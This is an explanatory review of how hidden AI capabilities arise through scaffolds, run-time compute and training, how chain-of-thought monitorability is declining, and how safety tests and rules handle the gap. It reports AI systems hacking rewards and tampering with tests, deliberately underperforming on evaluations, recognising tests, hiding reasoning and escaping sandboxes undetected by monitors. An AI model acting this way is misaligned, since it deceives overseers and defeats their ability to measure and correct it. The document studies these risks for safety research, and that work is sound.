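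Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting research computing power. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. The companies would then move computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and to other work, such as safety research. In one illustration, the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, by about a year. Tadepalli's analysis also supports such rules, because it attributes more of recent progress to research computing power.

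When the cap ended, companies could switch the chips back to research. Larsen and Dean accept that their cap would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover, and want governments to spend the year setting up a more lasting system. Under the formula, a temporary cap with nothing to follow it could mostly exchange late time for early time.

Amodei proposes that companies keep training models but slow down enough to make each one safe and have outside evaluators confirm it. This should leave fewer accumulated methods to be put to use suddenly than a full stop would, and people would still see the intermediate models. He wants to limit the rate of progress first among companies in democratic countries and then, if possible, through an agreement with authoritarian governments. Any slowdown that covers only some developers leaves the others free to use the accumulated methods.

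A pause in training would also give people time to find out what existing models can do, the opposite of its effect on hardware. Christiano wrote that if existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design, the most important thing would be to notice, slow down progress beyond GPT-4 and do the transformative work with relatively safe models. Finding improvements early and slowing the training of larger models can therefore be parts of the same plan. Early discovery is much less worthwhile if companies use the better agents to train larger models sooner.

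### Do slow organisations make the gap safer?

The arguments so far concern when AI systems gain abilities. Kapoor and colleagues think the speed of human and organisational change will determine when those abilities transform society. Two of them set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they point out that a drug discovered by AI would still need years of clinical trials. They see the next task as finding out how to make trials faster and more efficient.

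If they are right, drawing out a hidden ability early will often change little at first. Hospitals, banks and ministries would have time to prepare after it is discovered and before it is widely used. Slow adoption would also hold back the revenue that pays for more chips, and so weaken one source of negative clawback.

This protection covers only uses that require an organisation to change how it works. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did not have to wait for anyone to redesign a workflow, and a criminal can try a new scaffold on the day it appears. AI companies also adopt new agents unusually quickly, as Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research shows. Any speedup that agents bring to AI research therefore happens partly in some of the organisations that this bottleneck slows least.

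Slow change within organisations can even make a hidden ability more dangerous, because most defenders work in organisations. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software during the first weeks of Project Glasswing. It says the bottleneck in cyber defence has already moved from finding flaws to repairing them fast enough. If an attacker elicits the same ability from a model, a hospital that takes weeks to install a repair is exposed for all of that time.

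Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they do not claim that slow adoption is enough to keep people safe. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. They think slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake. The delay between discovery and wide use reduces the danger only if institutions use it for repairs and reforms, and institutions cannot prepare specifically for an ability that nobody has yet found.

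## Are scaffolded agents safer than larger models of equal ability?

Christiano's tentative hope that better agents would do more good than harm rested partly on the clawback and partly on the view that how an agent gets its abilities affects how safe it is. Suppose two agents can each complete an eight-hour programming job. One is a very strong model in a simple loop that works out most of its approach internally. The other is a weaker model in a scaffold that makes it write a plan, do one small piece at a time and pass each piece to a reviewer. Christiano thinks the second agent is safer. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a similar case in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023).

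The comparison is between systems of equal ability. Adding a scaffold to a model usually makes it more capable, so the claim does not imply that scaffolding a model makes it safer.

### Why the weaker model might be safer

Christiano had in mind agents whose parts do tasks people understand and pass readable text to one another. AutoGPT's list of sub-tasks is a simple example of such text. If an agent told to cut a company's electricity bill adds "get access to the payroll system" to its list, a person or a second model can see the entry before the agent acts on it. A model that plans internally might output only the command to get that access.

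A weaker model is also less likely to deceive its developers. Researchers worry that a model could acquire its own goals and behave well in training only so that developers don't change it. To do this, it would have to recognise when it is being trained, work out what its developers want to see, and act that way without revealing its goals. Christiano links this risk to the complexity of the model that training optimises end to end. Several weak models could still deceive people together, but they would have to coordinate through text that people can read.

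A scaffolded agent also doesn't need training on a measurable final goal. Such training can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way nobody intended. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent that was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its trainers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. Christiano's kind of agent instead takes steps that its model predicts a person would approve of. But reward hacking can return if the scaffold includes a rater. One reader pointed out that the agent might come to make whatever proposals the rater scores highly, good or bad.

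A scaffold gives more chances to intervene, because control returns to an ordinary program after every step. The program can block an action, withdraw a tool or ask a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful plan leaves signs in ten steps and a checker notices them in any one step 30% of the time. If the checks were independent, the checker would catch the plan 97% of the time, compared with 30% for a single check. Real checks are not independent, because all ten would fail if the model left the plan out of its text altogether.

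### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini define a language agent as a program that stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences and calls a language model to process them. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents ran on GPT-3.5. One resident, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking neighbours for votes. Anyone could read what the agent was trying to do in its memory.

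They argue that goals in ordinary language avoid many of the problems with rewards. If the instruction is to put the red brick on the blue one, a model with common sense has no reason to flip the brick, because the goal isn't defined by height. Language also separates ends from means. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When they moved it to a place with many keys and few chests, it collected keys as a goal in itself. An agent with a written instruction to open chests can work out that spare keys are useless.

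To illustrate how this might change the risk, they start from estimates that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. Each probability assumes that developers have built an AI with general, human-like abilities and that the statements in the earlier rows are true.

| Step in the argument | Carlsmith | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
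| Some systems meet conditions that lead them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The two revised totals differ by a factor of nearly 40, depending on whether a "very substantial" reduction means a tenth of the original probability or half of it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer these totals as illustrations. The totals also reflect their judgement that developers will widely deploy agents of this kind, partly because customers prefer systems they can understand.

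Their argument depends on the model inside the agent being trustworthy. They imagine an agent built on a future "GPT-10" that has developed its own goals and secretly serves them through its plan for a Valentine's Day party. They reply that the model would have no information about the scaffold and no indication that its output was driving an agent. Its parameters would not change while it ran, so any long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could find it.

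The reply about ignorance is weaker now, because developers train models specifically to work as agents, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to learn how their own test's scorer worked. The point about memory is stronger, but it holds only if the text reflects what the model is doing. Research from 2023 found that GPT-3.5 and an early Claude sometimes wrote reasoning supporting an answer the prompt had hinted at, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could not reproduce this with GPT-4.

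One suggestion is that the safest path may be to give agents better memory and tools while leaving the reasoning to a model no stronger than GPT-4. If developers do use a stronger model, GPT-4 could grade its plans. But additional training improved GPT-4 far more than METR's scaffold work did, so a company that relied on scaffolds alone would probably have fallen far behind its competitors.

An agent that reliably follows instructions can also follow a criminal's. Yum, a critic, argues that easier alignment may therefore reduce safety overall. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but replies that the original claim was about people losing control of AI, not deliberate misuse.

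### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in 2023 that Christiano was describing agents that did not work. AutoGPT split tasks into readable pieces, but it performed badly. Habryka expected developers to take a faster route, end-to-end training, in which a model practises whole tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a good outcome, without anyone specifying the steps. The result would still be a language model with tools, but its work might not be split into pieces that people could follow. He considered this one of the worst ways for AI to develop, because such agents would be hard to audit or align.

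Christiano replied that models reasoned better when they wrote more, and that they did so almost entirely by copying how people reason. He thought this would continue. He also said he was defending better scaffold engineering, and that knowledge of it would do little to help anyone train agents end to end.

Their exchange contains several predictions that are now possible to check.

| Prediction in 2023 | Made by | By December 2026 |
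|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning and tools will gain an ever larger advantage over instant answers | Christiano | Probably right |
| End-to-end training will make at most a marginal difference | Christiano | Wrong |
| Agents trained on outcomes will still reason in human-looking steps and use human tools | Christiano | Right so far |
| Splitting a task among separate prompts has a 50% chance of helping about as much as written reasoning | Christiano | Unclear |
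| Agents could become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appears | Christiano | Probably wrong |
| Developers will do more end-to-end training, with large gains | Habryka | Right |
| Written reasoning will become less faithful, and internal reasoning will take over | Habryka | Partly right |

Habryka's main prediction was already coming true around the time of the exchange. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the company's first convincing results on training reasoning models to mid-2023. Outcome-based training later produced long chains of reasoning that prompting had not brought out.

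Christiano was right about the form of the work, since agents still write their reasoning in ordinary language and use command lines and browsers designed for people. The table marks separate prompts as "unclear" because scaffolds that divide up work have produced gains ranging from almost nothing to more than 20 points, depending on the model and task.

The dispute over internal reasoning continued after 2023. Another commenter said Habryka's prediction had been largely falsified, because models were unreliable at combining even two facts without writing out their reasoning. Habryka replied that models need visible reasoning only for problems at the limit of their ability and can solve the rest internally. On that view, more of a model's reasoning becomes hidden as the model improves.

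### How much can people still read?

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) contains the most direct test of whether a weaker model is more monitorable at equal ability. The researchers trained a series of models whose main training runs differed in computation by a factor of about 100, gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning, and compared models that scored equally well on mathematics, science and programming.

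A smaller model that reasoned at length could do about as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, it needed more computation at run time and was slightly less capable, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. This supports Christiano, with some limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and it varied how long the models reasoned but did not add planners or reviewers. Results on mathematics also may not carry over to agents. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* notes that some developers train models for agent work separately, so their reasoning text in that work may have different properties.

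The same study found little sign of the damage Habryka feared. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then barely changed. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what appeared in their reasoning.

By the end of 2026 the evidence looked worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

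AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models omit content in ordinary use.

A third test measured whether a monitor would notice an agent trying to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what the agent can reach. The monitor saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model that AISI calls DERWENT succeeded undetected in 32% of its attempts.

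These percentages leave out refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions. This is consistent with 凤凰网's report that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

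The models' awareness of testing makes such results harder to interpret. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the decline came faster than they had expected.

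#### What is causing the decline?

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examines two abilities that can make reasoning text less informative: solving problems without writing anything down, and controlling what the text contains. The study links them to different parts of development. The ability to work without text rises as the base model (the model produced by the main training run) gets better at prediction, and also with some changes to a model's internal design. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over what the text contains.

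The study measures prediction by perplexity, where lower is better. If a model's average loss is L bits per token, its perplexity is 2ᴸ, so a loss of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8 and a loss of 2 bits gives 4. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without visible reasoning.

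OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. This strengthens the case for using weaker base models, which have to do more of their reasoning in text.

There is still dispute over how much of the decline is unavoidable. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability to its greater ability and denies that the model's internal design or direct pressure on its reasoning caused it. According to the post, if ability is the only cause, this kind of monitoring is unlikely to last another year unless someone actively improves it.

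Training mistakes are another possible cause. OpenAI accidentally let the reasoning text of some models affect their rewards, which could teach a model to write what scores well. The company found no sign of substantial harm. Redwood Research judges in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that this evidence removes about 80% of the added concern. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that badly chosen rewards can also make reasoning less informative.

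Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss of monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training models directly to produce informative reasoning, which improved monitorability even where it had already declined. Nobody yet knows how well the improvement lasts through further training.

### Which scaffold discoveries keep the work readable?

Everything the parts of a scaffolded agent pass to one another, including written plans, memory files and tool requests, has to go through the scaffold, so whoever builds the scaffold can read it even when the model leaves out its reasoning. This matters most to people outside the AI companies. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and that Anthropic's Mythos models omit theirs by default.

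How much work happens between those messages depends on the model. If a scaffold splits an eight-hour job into pieces as long as the model can handle without writing anything, 6-minute pieces produce 80 results to inspect and 40-minute pieces produce 12. This is only an illustration, because AISI's figures are for mathematics problems, but a stronger model can make the same scaffold much less informative.

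Large groups of agents create a different problem, because they may exchange more messages than people have time to read, even if each message is readable. Agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before and during the Hugging Face attack. A person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 580 hours to read them all. A scaffold that coordinates a thousand agents therefore lacks much of the safety advantage of one that coordinates three, unless people can rely on other AI systems to read the messages.

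Automated searches for scaffolds are somewhere in between. Systems such as HarnessFlow produce programs and prompts that people can inspect, but select among them by test score, which brings back some of the pressure towards a measurable goal that scaffolds were supposed to avoid.

The readable part can disappear when developers train a scaffold's behaviour into the model. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompt, developers then trained models to do it, and models can now do some of the same work without writing the steps. Christiano expected something like this. He thought the obvious approach was to improve performance by splitting up tasks, then train the model to match that performance on its own.

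Christiano wanted the rewards in that training to depend on an overseer's judgement of each proposed action, regardless of what happened afterwards. If an agent repairing a program is rewarded for passing the tests, it can earn the reward by tampering with them, but an overseer who reads the proposed change can reject it. He thought this approach might not be competitive by itself, in which case developers would have to introduce rewards for outcomes carefully. Developers have since trained heavily on outcomes.

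### Is scaffold progress the safer kind?

A weaker model that matches a stronger one by doing more of its work in readable steps still looks safer. OpenAI's comparison supports this for monitoring, though nobody has shown how much the readable steps reduce the risk of deception. But a scaffold reduces risk this way only if a developer uses it instead of a stronger model, and developers have mostly combined better scaffolds with stronger models. In 2023 Christiano also hoped that good scaffolds would make training on outcomes less attractive, but the gains from that training have been too large for this to happen.

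Limits on base models would make developers more likely to use scaffolding instead of larger models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a measure for shared safety standards among developers. Such a standard could cap how well a base model may predict text. Progress would continue under such a cap. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates that open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity have improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (range 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models.

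A cap on base models would probably slow the growth of unwritten reasoning, which improves as perplexity falls. It would do less to limit models' control over what they write, because that control can grow with reinforcement learning. Developers would have more reason to expand reinforcement learning if they could no longer improve the base model.

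## What does a hidden gap do to safety tests and rules?

A cap on perplexity, like most existing safety rules for AI, would cover the model but not what people later build around it. Under the existing rules, a developer tests a model before release, compares the result with a danger threshold and chooses safeguards to match. If the tests miss part of what the model can do, the safeguards will suit a weaker system than the one people end up using.

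### From a test score to a decision

OpenAI calls its two main thresholds High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The safeguards are meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. When GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, OpenAI treated all three versions as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. OpenAI then adapted the safeguards to what each version could do, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

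A hypothetical example shows how this can go wrong. A developer tests its models on 100 hacking tasks and requires strict safeguards, such as identity checks on users and automatic monitoring of their requests, for any model that solves at least 50. Its new model solves 38, so the developer releases it with light safeguards.

| Month | What changes | Tasks the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| March | The developer tests and releases the model | 38 |
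| May | A hobbyist publishes a better scaffold | 46 |
| July | Users start running that scaffold with a much larger token budget | 54 |

By July the model is past the threshold, although its parameters haven't changed since March. Neither improvement would have been enough alone. Unless the developer tests the model again, the light safeguards stay in place.

More careful testing in March could have brought the score closer to the truth. METR (2024) suggests that testers start with basic elicitation and then sort the remaining failures by how easy they are to fix. Some failures, such as submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left, have a simple fix that works on nearly every task. Testers should repair these or count the runs as successes. Other failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Testers should work on these using practice tasks,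 but count any that remain in the final test as real failures. Some cases fall in between because a fix for one task causes trouble on another. For instance, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens.

If seven of the model's 62 failures in March had simple fixes, its corrected score would be 45, only five below the threshold. METR describes its advice as informed guesswork because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

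### Why rules centred on the model can fail

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, give the fullest account of the problem in *Position*. They describe three ways that rules centred on the model can fail. Developers may be unable to elicit a dangerous ability. They may find the ability but be unable to make it safe, for example because users keep getting around the safeguards. Or missing an ability may do more harm than it used to, so that an error rate people once tolerated becomes unacceptable.

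Goemans and colleagues focus on failures of elicitation, which they argue become more likely as more of AI's progress comes from sources other than the base model. They identify three such sources.

#### Run-time computation

Extra computation can help a weaker model catch up with a stronger one. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat Google's generally superior Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This is a problem for safety rules, which largely depend on open-weight models staying behind closed ones, which companies can monitor and restrict. A criminal who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may be able to get the same help by running an open-weight model for longer.

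#### Systems built around the model

Only a few products built on language models extend what the best models can do. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gives a model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code and used it for cyber espionage. A developer can't try every scaffold its customers might build, and once somebody publishes a good one, anyone can copy it.

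#### Restricted assets

Governments hold things that a developer can't include in its tests, such as classified data on pathogens, undisclosed software flaws and military hardware. Only a few organisations could combine these with a model, and outsiders have almost no way to estimate how much more capable it would become. To show that the gain could be large, Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would. That figure is a poor guide because it comes from a survey by Davidson and colleagues, where the data was a collection of scientific papers and the test was in mathematics. Davidson and colleagues also called some of their estimates for that data implausibly high, and a more direct comparison put the gain at over 67-fold.

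The sources also combine. A hacking agent might need both a scaffold to recognise security flaws and a large budget to search thousands of programs for them. Goemans and colleagues expect further problems if developers build models that keep learning after release, because the parameters would then change too and earlier tests would have been run on a different version of the model.

### Does the base model still set the limit?

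One objection is that this doesn't change the risk much, because a scaffold can only do what its model makes possible. Big Sleep and the other well-known examples ran on models at or near the frontier. If that is typical, regulators could watch the strongest base models and worry less about everything else.

Goemans and colleagues accept that base models still matter and want other rules to supplement the existing ones. But they argue that even if the most capable system does not improve, cheap improvements let everyone else do more, so more people become able to cause serious harm.

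This is a good reply for misuse, since the number of people who can do harm matters as much as what the best-equipped people can do. It is weaker for a takeover by AI systems, where the strongest systems probably matter most. AISI's results give some support to each side. The Astra models solved a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. So the base model sets a limit, but a badly designed test can misestimate it.

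### When can a test put a limit on risk?

A high score shows that a model can do something. Safety decisions more often rest on a low score, which is reassuring only if nobody is going to do much better later. Redwood Research therefore defines a capability evaluation by its purpose, which is to produce an upper limit on how much harm particular models could do in a particular setting. Suppose a company worries that its AI programmer might hide backdoors, or secret ways in, in the company's code. The evaluation has four steps:

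1. Choose a measure of the risk, such as the number of backdoors added per month.
2. Build test tasks that resemble the real work or contain its easier parts.
3. Get the model to do as well as it can on those tasks.
4. Use the results to estimate an upper limit for the real setting.

The third step involves two separate problems, one about people and one about the model.

#### Testers against later users

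To test whether people could misuse a model, testers need at least as much labour and skill as those people would have. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try to misuse the model and are probably more skilled. If these contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, lone terrorists probably can't either.

The public can spend far more time on a model than the same team can. In four weeks, 100 people working full time put in about 16,000 hours. If 10,000 enthusiasts then each experiment with the model for five hours a week, they will put in 2.6 million hours in a year, over 160 times as many. Testers can make up for some of this difference with better access. For example, they can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, or fine-tune it when customers can't. They can also use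 whatever the enthusiasts publish, which is why Redwood Research thinks a professional team can stay ahead of lone terrorists, provided it repeats the tests as methods improve.

#### Whether the result generalises

The model itself might also behave differently in real use. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains the model to do its best on five of them and tests it on the other five. One of the test tasks is secretly cooperating with another AI system. The model does badly at it, but this doesn't prove that it can't do it. It might be underperforming on purpose on that task alone, and the training would not have corrected this because none of the five training tasks resembled it.

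A model that deliberately underperforms risks being detected or retrained. It may stand out if it fails only a few important tasks, because it will be oddly bad at them for its general ability, while failing many tasks gives its developers more chances to train the habit away. But this helps only if testers know roughly what score to expect, and nobody knows that for an unusual skill such as fooling a device that reads the model's internal activity.

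When Redwood Research published this analysis, its author thought models were not yet capable of such targeted underperformance. Developers can no longer rely on that assumption as confidently, because Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test. Fine-tuning remains the best check, and experiments with password-locked models suggest it usually works, at least on abilities that researchers hid themselves.

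### What developers and governments can do

#### Leave a safety margin

The simplest remedy is to act before a model reaches the danger threshold. In the invented case, a margin of 15 tasks would have triggered the strict safeguards at 35 tasks, so the model would have had them from the start. Davidson and colleagues point out that developers can also build the margin into the scoring. In 2023, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts, and considered the threshold reached if the model passed half of the tasks.

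Nobody knows how big the margin should be. METR ran its 2024 comparison of scaffolds partly to find out, but the gaps in that study and later ones ranged from about zero to nearly 30 percentage points. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. According to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy, the company admitted in October 2024 that its methods could not predict with confidence how large that buffer needed to be. It also found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or picking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of having missed much was low.

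Large margins are also expensive because they put strict safeguards on models that may never become dangerous, so companies have a commercial reason to prefer small margins. METR tries to counter this in its guidelines by asking testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that they believe the margin is sufficient. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat the score. This would at least show which testers tend to be overconfident.

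#### Test for a particular attacker

Nobody can find the limit of what a model could do, so Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get it to do in a given time. Some thresholds already take this form. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold covers people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, that want to make new weapons of these kinds.

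A tester can run such a test, but its result goes out of date. If prices fall 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a test meant to cover the next year should give the imagined attacker about 13 times the real budget, and one meant to cover two years should give about 169 times. Prices for long agent tasks may fall more slowly, but a test that uses only today's budget will still be too optimistic.

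#### Test again when methods improve

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the tests and tighten the safeguards at any time. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public rankings of agents, code-sharing sites and social media for new methods. Davidson and colleagues add that developers may need a smaller safety margin if they monitor how customers use a model and can block dangerous uses.

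Repeat tests find a problem only after it has appeared. If the developer in the invented case tests every six months, the model will have been past the threshold for two months by September. Testing more often can also make the tests worse. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late because its staff wanted to improve the elicitation, and then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so the work would be less rushed. Monitoring public websites will also miss scaffolds built by spies and criminals, who have no reason to publish them.

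Cloud companies could in principle look for the unusually heavy computing that a hidden attack might need. Goemans and colleagues see serious legal and technical obstacles to this and doubt that such use will stand out. Their doubt seems justified, since AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average.

#### Forecast the gap

Forecasts work best for run-time computation, where gains often follow a regular curve. If each doubling of the token budget adds three tasks to the model's score of 38, the score will reach 50 after four doublings, or 16 times the original budget. The developer can then ask when ordinary users will be able to afford that many tokens.

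No similar curve exists for scaffolds, because a large improvement may depend on one person's idea. It is hard to measure even how much restricted assets add today. In a template for companies without a full safety framework, METR asks companies to forecast how much training computation would take their models past the thresholds, and to try several scaffolds when they test agents. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but Goemans and colleagues think developers can't yet base safety decisions on them.

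#### Prepare for the harm

Some defences work whatever method an attacker used to get help from a model, even a new scaffold. Someone who has designed a dangerous virus with AI still has to obtain the genetic material. The US government's AI Action Plan therefore requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and similar products only from suppliers with strong screening.

This is the only remedy that doesn't depend on measuring the gap first. But each defence blocks one route to harm and may take years to build. For example, a rule for federally funded researchers doesn't cover buyers without federal funding.

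### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

Most of these remedies depend on the developer being able to reverse its decisions. When the developer in the invented case discovers in September that its model has passed the threshold, it can add the strict safeguards for every user within days. If it had published the parameters in March, people would already have their own copies, where the developer could not add safeguards. METR expects small amounts of fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals, so the safeguards already in those copies would not last long.

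A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights therefore has to allow for every method anyone will invent while the model is in use. The testers would have to stand in for everyone who works on AI, now and later, and Redwood Research thinks a developer probably can't assemble such a team. A safety margin would have to be large enough to cover years of unknown improvements. Rules that hold a particular company responsible also work badly, because the person who adds the dangerous scaffold may have no connection with the developer.

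Theft creates the same situation by accident, which is one of the reasons METR gives for leaving a margin even on closed models.

Before publishing a model, developers can still fine-tune it on dangerous tasks, as an attacker would, to see whether the ability is hidden or missing. A model that needs thousands of expert demonstrations before it becomes dangerous is a much smaller risk than one that needs a handful. Outside researchers can also study an open-weight model freely and warn people about what they find, though by then nobody can withdraw it.

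### What current rules require

The main laws rely heavily on documents the companies write themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, and they must monitor their models after release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Goemans and colleagues group New York's 2025 legislation with these rules, which focus on how developers build and release models.

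How much these laws require on elicitation therefore depends heavily on what companies promise in their frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Four of the criteria directly concern hidden abilities.

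| What the framework should do | Highest score | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Show that elicitation matches what attackers could manage | OpenAI, 90% | Five companies at 0% |
| Say how often the company will repeat its tests | Anthropic, 100% | Seven at 10% or less |
| Allow for improvements after training | Anthropic and Microsoft, 50% | Seven at 10% or less |
| Track outside changes, such as cheaper elicitation | Google DeepMind, 50% | Ten at 10% or less |

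These scores measure written promises, so a company may do more or less than its framework requires. The results are also a year old. Since then, Anthropic has rewritten its policy, and OpenAI has added a second framework to meet the Californian and European rules.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected to almost the same words in an earlier OpenAI document, because such tests are meant to find an upper limit. The objection is fair, since admitting that a model may be more capable than its score doesn't tell anyone how much more capable. OpenAI partly addresses this by treating a model as past a threshold when it can't rule this out, which it says it has already done. It also promises "appropriate safety margins",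 but doesn't say how large they are.

Under Anthropic's older policy, testers had to judge whether a model would stay below the thresholds "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". They had to allow for ordinary improvements but not surprising ones, so the policy did not cover the sudden jumps that come from fixing a bottleneck.

The current version of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, relies more on regular review. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report covering every model then publicly available, so older models are reviewed again as methods improve. If it releases a significantly more capable model, it must do an extra analysis straight away. A new scaffold for a model already released would normally not be reviewed until the next regular report. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether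 a model has passed a threshold. This lets its staff use better tests as they appear, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has followed its policy.

The laws also use training computation to decide which models they cover. Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023 that such rules would miss improvements made after training that take little computation. Toolformer is a small example. It beat GPT-3 on several tests with about a twentieth of the training computation, so a legal threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-3 but not Toolformer.

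## Should findings about hidden abilities be published?

Lawmakers, safety researchers and the public can prepare for a hidden ability only if they know about it, but telling them usually also informs everyone who might misuse it. In most cases, researchers can publish some parts of a finding without the rest, and the parts differ greatly in how much they help someone build a more capable agent.

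Suppose a team builds a scaffold that lets an open-weight model detect serious flaws in hospital software. The table lists what the team could publish, from least to most useful to someone building a similar scaffold.

| Kind of information | In this case | What a builder gains |
|---|---|---|
| That the ability exists | A statement that the model can find such flaws | A reason to look for the method |
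| Test scores | The agent found 31 of 50 planted flaws | A score to beat |
| Test tasks | The 50 programs with planted flaws | A way to measure every attempted improvement |
| Transcripts | Complete records of the agent's runs | Examples of what works and where the agent goes wrong |
| Scaffold design | The program and its prompts | The ability itself, ready to run |
| Training methods | The data and procedure for training the skill into a model | A way to give the ability to other, stronger models |

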